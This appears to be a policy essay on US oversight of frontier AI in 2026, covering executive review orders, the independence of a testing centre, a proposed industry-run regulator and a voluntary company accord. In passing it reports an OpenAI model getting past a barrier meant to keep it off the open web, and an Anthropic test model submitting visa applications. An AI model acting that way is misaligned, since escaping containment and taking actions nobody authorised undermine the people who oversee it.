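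In August 2025 the Trump administration agreed to license Nvidia and AMD to export certain chips to China in return for 15% of the revenue from those sales. In the Defense Department dispute, a federal judge found that the administration had punished Anthropic for its criticism. Greg Brockman of OpenAI and his wife gave $25 million in 2025 to a political committee that supports Trump. There is no evidence that they got anything for the money. But if the government had to approve every model, people would suspect a favour whenever it cleared OpenAI's quickly and Anthropic's slowly, and they would have no way to find out whether they were right.

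The fear extends beyond Trump's opponents. In a report on federal pressure on social media platforms, the Senate Commerce Committee warned that unelected officials have "outsized power" whoever is president, and asked Congress to make agencies' contacts with private companies more transparent. If Republicans gave Trump an approval power because they trust him, his successors would have it too.

Inspectors general, who investigate misconduct inside federal agencies and might expose such abuse, are weaker than they were. CBPP (2025), a left-leaning think tank, counted 17 Senate-confirmed inspectors general whom Trump had fired and 28 offices without a confirmed leader. *Undoing Accountability* (2026), by the advocacy group Public Citizen, connected several of the removals to reports that criticised the administration. Its judgement of Trump's motives is open to argument, but the vacancies are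 a problem whatever the motives were.

#### Who the testing centre answers to

CAISSI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, is the closest thing the United States has to a technical regulator for AI. On November 8 the Associated Press reported that the centre's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office (ABC News, *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting*, 2026). Its sources were two former government officials, who spoke anonymously to protect current staff. The White House did not answer specific questions about the centre.

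Critics worry about politicised decisions on matters such as cybersecurity and biological weapons. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists said she hopes for "nonpartisan or bipartisan technocratic experts". The closer ties may have an innocent explanation, since Reuters reported that a White House official spoke in October of coordination problems.

The informality is the worst part of the arrangement. If a statute put the centre under the White House, Congress could at least question the person in charge. When staff formally answer to the Commerce Department and informally to someone else, outsiders don't know who can ask them to change a finding.

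The centre has stopped publishing its evaluations, which makes this worse. The Standing's *White House orders federal AI-testing unit CAISI to stop publishing model evaluations* (2026), which draws on a *Wall Street Journal* report, says the White House gave the order in June, after the centre had published more than 40 evaluations. The reason was apparently national security, and a detailed account of how a model breaks into networks could help criminals. But the British institute published its December results while working with the UK's cyber agency, so some disclosure must be compatible with security. A testing centre could publish its conclusions and give the sensitive details to Congress in private. If it did neither, a company whose model got a harsh verdict could not show that a rival's model had done worse and escaped one.

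#### How much procedure can help

Supporters of regulation can partly answer this objection by giving officials less discretion. If every developer has to wait 60 days, an official cannot do one of them a favour. The rule is crude because it delays safe and dangerous models alike, but that uniformity also makes it hard to abuse. Amodei's proposal would still leave some discretion. In the text that Lifland quotes, the wait applies to models with "significantly greater capabilities", and a qualified agency could extend it substantially. Somebody would have to judge which models meet that description and which need a longer wait.

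A power to block is also safer than pre-release approval in one respect. An agency that wants to block a model has to issue a decision, which the company can challenge, while an agency that never approves one may leave a judge nothing to review. Congress could add deadlines, written reasons and a quick appeal. These measures help more against an official who wants to appear lawful than against a president who ignores statutory limits, as the administration did when it dismissed FTC commissioners whom the statute protected.

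Supporters can also point out that refusing to create a regulator would not prevent political misuse. Trump and Hegseth used purchasing laws against Anthropic, and Trump used export licences to make his bargain with Nvidia. A narrow statute for frontier AI might even give companies rights they lack now. An approval power would still be more dangerous than purchasing laws or export licences, because it would reach a company's whole business.

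### Comparing the institutions

The response to two Boeing 737 MAX crashes shows how differently the institutions perform. The crashes, in October 2018 and March 2019, killed 346 people. The FAA grounded the model quickly, three days after the second crash, although China and most other countries had acted first. The FAA had let Boeing employees do much of the certification work, so it relied partly on the company's expertise. Its independence was also doubtful, since Boeing's chief executive had phoned Trump the day before the grounding to say the aircraft was safe. Congress changed the certification law in December 2020, 21 months after the second crash, and Boeing accepted liability for that crash in November 2021.

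The table compares the bodies that might regulate frontier AI on four tests. "Independence" means independence from both the president and the companies.

| Body | Speed | Expertise | Independence | Durability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House offices, using existing powers | Days for an order | Secret intelligence, but few technical staff | Weak | Ends when a president changes his mind |
| A new agency under a statute | A year or more to set up, then days in an emergency | Potentially the best, if Congress pays for it | Depends on fixed terms, published findings and appeals | Strong, though Congress can cut its budget |
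| State law | Months or years to pass | Limited, with no regular access to secret intelligence | Strong against the president, less so against local politics | Good until Congress pre-empts it |
| Liability in court | Years, and usually after the harm | Expert witnesses, one case at a time | Strong | Strong |

State governments can act faster than people might expect. After the Hugging Face attack, California's governor ordered officials to recommend a wider definition of the incidents that developers must report. LawAI wants the state's emergency office to have the power to add new kinds of incident by regulation, without waiting for the legislature each time. But state officials can also abuse their power. In 2024 the Supreme Court ruled unanimously that the National Rifle Association could pursue its claim that the head of New York's financial regulator had pressed insurers to cut ties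 with the group. The same agency will receive developers' disclosures under the RAISE Act.

Courts are the most independent option but also the slowest, so they would be a poor first defence against a swarm of agents but a good place to appeal against a regulator. A new agency is the most likely to have the needed expertise and could do well on the other tests, but Congress would have to create it, and Trump could veto the bill.

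### What the president is needed for

Two of the arguments for executive regulation, that outsiders bear the harm and that developers hold the information, support regulation by almost any regulator, federal or state. A body with some independence from the president could receive incident reports and inspect laboratories at least as well as the White House. Independence matters more than speed for this work because evaluators would see trade secrets and write reports that could ruin a company.

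Diplomacy with China, export controls, the handling of secret intelligence and emergency stops need the executive whatever else Congress decides. American law already has two designs for an emergency stop. A federal mine inspector who finds an imminent danger can order the miners out at once, and the owner can then appeal to an independent commission. A federal inspector who finds an imminent danger in a factory has to ask a court to intervene if the employer won't act. Anthropic's October draft bill followed the factory design. The mine design suits a model that may already be spreading across other people's computers, provided that the order covers one model, states its reasons and expires within a couple of weeks unless a judge extends it.

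A president could abuse the power to order a two-week stop too, since even that could hurt a company in a close race. But it would be much harder to use as a standing threat than a rule requiring the administration's approval before any model's public release. The inspector would also need evidence, which at present would have to come largely from the companies or from a small testing centre without a permanent director.

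## Voluntary agreements and industry self-regulation in place of rules

The Trump administration has tried to get that evidence by asking companies for it. In June 2026 it invited developers to submit new models for review. Officials then drafted an order to create an industry-run regulator, but let the draft stall. In September the administration signed an accord in which six companies promised to do their own checks.

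Biden's White House had also relied on voluntary commitments. The testing commitments that Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made in July 2023 were non-binding and covered only future models more capable than those already available, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #16*. No one was assigned to check whether the companies complied. Jennifer Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, later scored the 16 companies that had signed by then, based on what they had made public. OpenAI scored 83%, but the average was a little over half, and 11 companies scored zero on protecting their models from theft. A company can guard its models well without publishing how, so the low scores may partly reflect secrecy.

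### The June order, step by step

Trump's order of June 2, 2026 covers only models that are unusually good at hacking. The procedure in the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* has four steps:

1. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) uses classified tests to set a threshold of hacking ability, after consulting other officials. A model above the threshold is a "covered frontier model".
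2. A developer may ask the government whether a model it is still building will qualify.
3. If it does, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before other "trusted partners" receive the model.
4. The developer and the government choose those partners together. The partners get early access so that they can strengthen the security of critical infrastructure.

The 30 days end when the partners get the model, not when the public does, so the government may have it for well over a month before ordinary customers do. Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security* (2026), a law firm's note to clients, suggested that developers consider allowing time for the review in their release schedules.

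The order would not cover a model that could help someone make a pathogen but was poor at hacking, so it is much narrower than Anthropic's June framework.

The NSA runs the tests. The Commerce Department's testing centre had no role in the order, according to Axios' *AI+ Government*, although Trump added the commerce secretary to the list of officials to consult. Some secrecy is reasonable for tests of hacking ability, but a developer cannot determine on its own whether its model exceeds a secret threshold, and outsiders cannot check whether the NSA applies the same threshold to everyone.

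Trump had postponed an earlier version in May. That draft allowed up to 90 days of review, but some in the industry wanted 14, according to BGR Group (2026), a lobbying firm. The draft ruled out mandatory licensing, but Sacks still worried that voluntary reviews might become compulsory, Tech Policy Press reported. Writers at Lawfare, a legal website, thought the draft was about as modest as a federal measure on frontier AI could be. They concluded from the postponement that voluntary review was the most this administration would accept, rather than a first step towards stricter rules.

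#### If a company declines

A developer that declines the review breaks no rule, and Trump set no penalty for declining. Its only obvious loss is the government's help in choosing partners.

Refusal soon looked riskier. On June 12 the Commerce Department imposed export controls on two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which blocked foreign nationals from using them. Anthropic temporarily disabled both, according to Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026), a reprinted Bloomberg report. American customers lost access too, presumably because the company had no quick way to tell which users were foreign.

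Two weeks later OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to only a small group of partners. Altman called this "bad news" and said the government had requested it. On July 8 Axios reported that the administration had approved a general release.

*The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the left-leaning Center for American Progress, argues that these steps together amount to licensing without a statute. Adam Thierer of the libertarian R Street Institute made a similar complaint in the institute's *Trump promised to bring order to AI oversight. That lasted 2 weeks* (2026), saying that the administration's priorities seemed to have shifted to "taking down Anthropic".

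Calling this "licensing" overstates what two cases can show. These accounts don't establish that Anthropic had refused a review, and officials said they were responding to safety problems in its models. The centre itself accepts that the action may have been legitimate. Both cases also came before officials had finished the review framework, so they are weak evidence of how it works now. But OpenAI received its request just after the government had, in effect, shut down a competitor's best products, and few companies would feel free to refuse in that position.

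#### The August framework

Trump gave officials 60 days to design the review. CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* reports that on August 3 an official confirmed the framework was finished but would not describe it. Companies including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft went to Washington the next day to discuss it. Forlini (2026) reported in *Fortune* that the White House had no plans to publish the framework and that only a select group of companies would know the details.

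Security doesn't seem to require this much secrecy. The NSA's test questions may need protection, but a deadline or an appeal procedure doesn't. A bank that buys a model can't find out whether the government has reviewed it unless the developer says so. A company that thinks officials have treated it worse than a rival has no public text to cite. Trump also wrote that the order creates no enforceable rights against the government.

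The Center for American Progress gives the hypothetical example of officials making the Republican National Committee a trusted partner before an election and leaving out the Democratic National Committee. It doesn't allege that this has happened. Published criteria for choosing partners would make such favouritism much easier to detect.

### The regulator that stalled

Executives complained that the government was making up its policy case by case, and in July officials considered creating a permanent body. Claims Journal reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop a plan for an independent regulator that would report to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal agency that oversees financial markets. The model was the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a self-regulatory organisation, or industry body, that writes and enforces rules for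 American brokers under government supervision.

Demis Hassabis had published a similar idea on July 14. He proposed an industry-funded standards body with federal oversight and a board of independent technical experts. Developers would submit models up to 30 days before release for tests of dangerous cyber, biological and deceptive abilities. Participation would be voluntary at first, but later required to deploy models in the United States. Altman, Musk and Satya Nadella of Microsoft praised the plan.

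Officials then circulated a draft executive order to create a self-regulatory organisation, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls*. Progress had reportedly stopped by August 28 (Hess, 2026, *US still pinning down AI approach*). A week later, *Washington's two AI regulator options are both industry-run* (Constantin, 2026) reported that industry would run the regulator under either model then being considered. Mark Zuckerberg had reportedly phoned Trump about the proposal, according to the same article, but the call does not show that he stopped it.

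#### How FINRA works

Most of FINRA's power comes from federal law, and AI has no equivalent law.

| Part of the system | For brokers | For frontier AI today |
|---|---|---|
| Membership | Federal law requires almost every firm that trades securities for the public to join, and more than 3,000 have | Five or six developers might join, but no law makes them |
| Rules | FINRA drafts them, and the SEC approves or rejects them after public comment | Experts could draft tests, but no agency has the power to make them binding |
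| Inspection | Examiners can demand a member's records | Developers decide what to show, usually under a confidentiality agreement |
| Penalties | FINRA can fine, suspend or expel a member. In 2021 it fined the trading app Robinhood $57 million | A private body could fine only companies that had agreed to it by contract |
| Appeals | A member can appeal to the SEC and then to a federal court | A company could sue over the contract |

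Some of FINRA's features would carry over easily to an AI body, which could charge its members fees, pay its testers more than the civil service does, and update a technical test without waiting for Congress. But an executive order could not make membership compulsory, so joining Bessent's regulator would have been voluntary unless Congress required it. The compulsory stage of Hassabis's plan would probably need a statute as well.

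Even with a statute, a private body could not act alone against a developer. In November 2024 the D.C. Circuit ruled that FINRA probably cannot expel a firm until the SEC has had a chance to review the expulsion, because a private organisation may not use government power without supervision. An AI body trying to bar a company from the market would face the same argument, so it might be slow to act in an emergency.

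In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, three policy experts, two of them former senior AI officials in government, warn that an AI evaluator would learn national security secrets, such as a new way to attack a power grid. If it had early access to every laboratory's models, foreign spies would want to get inside it. Regulating brokers never posed this problem. The experts also point out that the evaluator would have no settled science to apply. A FINRA examiner can compare a broker's records with the law, but nobody has agreed how to show that a model is safe.

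#### Would it be easier to capture than an agency?

FINRA's predecessor, the National Association of Securities Dealers, shows how self-regulation can fail. In 1994 two economists, William Christie and Paul Schultz, examined 100 heavily traded stocks on the Nasdaq market, where dealers quoted prices in eighths of a dollar. For 70 of the stocks, the dealers almost never used odd eighths, which kept the gap between buying and selling prices at 25 cents or more. This looked like an unspoken agreement among the dealers, and it made trading more expensive for investors. The association was supposed to police the dealers, but in 1996 the SEC censured it for failing to enforce its rules and found that the dealers had too much influence over it. The association agreed to spend another $100 million on enforcement over five years and separated its regulators from its market business.

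The dealers had captured their regulator in the narrow sense, but two outsiders exposed the problem using public price data, and a government agency corrected it. A self-regulatory body for AI would also need a government agency to supervise it. Outsiders would have a harder time exposing problems, because developers do not publish records of what their models do inside the company.

Government agencies can miss the same fraud that self-regulators miss. The National Association of Securities Dealers and its successor, FINRA, inspected Bernard Madoff's brokerage for years without finding the largest Ponzi scheme in history. The SEC also missed it, despite receiving six serious complaints about Madoff, starting in 1992.

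The small number of AI developers would make capture easier in one way, because a body with six members would depend heavily on each one's fees and cooperation, while FINRA can offend almost any one of its members without much risk. Experts at the Council on Foreign Relations compare industry funding to the way bond issuers paid the rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis. FINRA tries to limit the problem by giving public representatives a majority on its board, but those representatives may develop conflicts of interest over time. The experts would therefore let companies pay for shared testing equipment but not for defining what counts as safe.

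Members might also write standards that suit themselves and burden newcomers, so companies could probably capture an industry body more easily than an agency. Sacks's criticism of Anthropic's proposals would be more persuasive against a regulator that the established laboratories paid for. But a president would probably find it harder to use an industry body than an agency to reward friends and punish critics, because the president would not control its budget or hire its staff.

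Self-regulation is also less necessary in AI than in securities. The SEC relies on FINRA partly because it could not inspect thousands of brokers itself, but a modest federal office could inspect six AI developers. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) noted that with roughly five frontier laboratories, government testing could be faster and more independent than building a new private system of assessors.

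### The September accord

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence was easier to agree on because it created no regulator. According to Stan (2026), in *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord*, the accord was Zuckerberg's idea and grew out of a conversation with House Speaker Mike Johnson at a state dinner for President Xi. Zuckerberg then circulated a draft, and Jensen Huang of Nvidia helped win support for it. The industry therefore wrote the first version of its own voluntary obligations.

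On September 29, Trump signed it with Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk, Zuckerberg and Huang. Satya Nadella and Jeff Bezos were at the same lunch, but Microsoft and Amazon, which had both joined the 2023 commitments, did not sign.

Each company that trains and deploys frontier models is supposed to have four layers of control, as Mascellino describes them:

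- Internal controls monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended, during training and after release. They cover cyber, biological and chemical risks, and should keep models from getting into other people's systems.
- An internal team checks that those controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
- An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
- An independent committee of the board of directors receives reports from the other three groups and makes sure that problems get fixed.

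The structure resembles the way large companies check their accounts, but in accounting the law supports each layer. After the Enron scandal, Congress made chief executives certify their companies' accounts, with prison as a possible penalty for lying, and set up a board to inspect the auditors. Under the accord, the outside auditor reports its findings to the company's directors, and none of the four layers requires the company to show those findings to the government or the public.

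*Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord* (Deutscher, 2026) reports that the signatories already had several of these practices in place. The practices had not always worked. The OpenAI model behind the Hugging Face attack had got past an internal barrier meant to keep it off the open web. An outside auditor might have found the weakness, so the third layer could be an improvement at companies that didn't already have one.

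The accord is more accurately described as a joint statement of good practice, though Trump called it "morally binding" and compared it to a constitution. The signatories agreed that turning the measures into law may eventually make sense. Amodei and Zuckerberg each described the accord as a start. Sacks, as Basu reported, said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety, and seemed to treat the matter as settled. The companies could therefore sign the same accord while disagreeing about whether legislation should follow.

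### From the accord to the December deadlines

The accord set no dates. In October, Jay Clayton's Super Intelligence Force became responsible for following up on it. The force's vice chairs are Emil Michael, a defence undersecretary; Andrew Ferguson of the FTC; and Scott Kupor, a former partner at Andreessen Horowitz.

The White House's AI task force adopted its charter on October 15, which gave it until February 12, 2027, to work out how the government should handle AI. It also asked the president's science and technology advisers for a report on risks to infrastructure, biological and other dual-use dangers, and control of the models, according to Gold (2026), in *White House’s AI task force gets to work*. Sacks, who co-chairs those advisers, has already rejected any approval regime, so the advisers will have to show that they considered one fairly.

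The Force's leaders were stricter about incident reporting than about rules. They warned the companies that "delayed notification" would "not be tolerated", and Michael began work on a system for laboratories to report hacks and other failures. The first case was an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications. But Stan (2026) reported in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* that the members discussed no new laws or rules at their October meeting. They did not say what they would do to a company that reported late.

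On December 3 the Force and the six signatories agreed on deadlines, which Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, listed:

| Deadline | What each company has committed to |
|---|---|
| December 31, 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety |
| December 31, 2026 | Hire an external auditor |
| December 31, 2026 | Announce a roadmap and timeline for technical safety controls |
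| January 31, 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls |
| January 31, 2027 | Aim to have an independent committee of the board meet and check the company's compliance |

The deadlines make the accord more definite, because anyone can check whether a company has hired an auditor by the end of the month, provided the company says whom it hired. But the last commitment is only to "aim" to hold a meeting, and the accord sets no date for finishing an audit. The order is also odd, because companies must hire auditors a month before they have minimum standards to audit against. Those standards will be internal, so an auditor might find that a company follows them perfectly and still think they are too low.

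### Refusal, checking, penalties and rivals

The table compares these arrangements with California's SB 53, and with a FINRA-style body that Congress had made compulsory.

| Arrangement | Can a developer refuse? | Who checks? | What does a breach cost? | Are outside rivals bound? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 commitments | Yes | Nobody in particular | Bad publicity | No |
| June order and August framework | On paper | The NSA, in secret | No stated penalty | No |
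| September accord and December deadlines | Yes | An auditor that the company hires | Bad publicity, and possibly an FTC case | No |
| Compulsory FINRA-style body | Only by staying out of the US market | The body's examiners | Fines, or exclusion from the market | Yes, if they operate in the US |
| California's SB 53 | No | The state, mainly from documents | Up to $1 million per violation | Yes, above the thresholds |

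A company can leave the accord at any time, though leaving just after an accident would look terrible. It is more likely to stay and do less. For example, it could meet the December deadline by hiring a friendly auditor for a narrow assignment. The experiment with pollution auditors in Gujarat suggests that it matters a great deal who chooses and pays the auditor. The companies could adopt the experiment's remedy without a law, by paying into a common fund and letting someone else assign the auditors, but the December commitments do not require it.

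A company that breaks its promises may still face legal consequences. The FTC could treat a false claim about an audit as deception, and it has often used this power against companies that broke their privacy promises. Facebook settled such a case in 2012 and paid $5 billion in 2019 after the FTC accused it of violating the settlement. Ferguson would be well placed to bring a case, since he leads the FTC and helped to agree on the deadlines. But the FTC would have a weaker case against a company that openly abandoned the accord, because that company would not have deceived anyone.

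California's largest fine would barely affect Google. The state law is stronger than the accord mainly because companies cannot withdraw from it and must publish a framework, which lets outsiders compare their promises with their conduct.

Rivals outside the accord include Microsoft and Amazon, as well as Chinese developers such as Moonshot, whose Kimi K3 model alarmed American investors in July. Their absence does little harm at present, because hiring an auditor costs a frontier developer almost nothing and gives non-signatories no real advantage. It would matter much more if the signatories agreed to wait 60 days before using each new model, because non-signatories could use that time to catch up. Voluntary agreements can therefore work for inexpensive precautions, but competition between the companies makes such agreements a poor way to slow development.

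### Speed, flexibility and what critics say about them

Speed is the best argument for what the administration has done. Zuckerberg's idea became a signed accord in about a week, and officials finished the June framework in 62 days. Congress passed none of its frontier AI bills during those months. An early promise to hire an auditor may do more good than a better rule in 2028, particularly if AI agents are already getting into other people's computers.

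The comparison is a little unfair to legislation, because most of the time saved came from leaving out the difficult parts. It would have taken more than a week to agree on who pays the auditor, what the auditor may publish and what happens after a bad report. Gold and Talcott (2026), in *Trump, Johnson preview a new AI self-policing pact*, noted questions about enforcement before the White House had released the text.

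Defenders also value flexibility. A useful test may be useless six months later, and officials can replace a test in a voluntary framework without formal rulemaking. This is a sound reason to keep technical details out of statutes but a weaker reason to leave out the duty to test, because Congress can require testing and let an agency choose the tests. The Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group, wanted something like this in June, when it called on Congress to make Trump's review mandatory, according to California Insider.

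Companies have found that flexibility can hurt them as well. An informal system lets officials adapt to a new danger, but also lets them treat two similar models differently. Anthropic and OpenAI complained about their treatment in June, and Bessent's plan appealed to the industry because it promised more certainty.

Nuclear power shows that self-regulation can work. After the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, American nuclear operators set up an institute to inspect one another's plants, because another accident anywhere might have closed them all. Joseph Rees argued in *Hostages of Each Other* (1994) that the institute greatly improved safety. But a federal regulator backed the institute. The institute criticised the managers of the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years with little effect, until the Nuclear Regulatory Commission shut the plant down in 1987 after finding that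 operators had been sleeping on duty.

The American chemical industry tried to regulate itself without that kind of support. After the Bhopal disaster in India, which killed thousands of people, it started a safety and environmental programme called Responsible Care, which at first had no real penalties for members that ignored it. Andrew King and Michael Lenox found in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000) that members were reducing their pollution more slowly than chemical companies that had not joined. Some members had probably joined to improve their reputations.

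AI developers have a motive similar to the nuclear operators', since a disaster at one laboratory could bring harsh rules for all of them. But the accord has no equivalent of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, and CAISSI, which reports informally to the White House, cannot close a laboratory. Before its 120 days end in February, the Super Intelligence Force could recommend that Congress create a regulator with that power.
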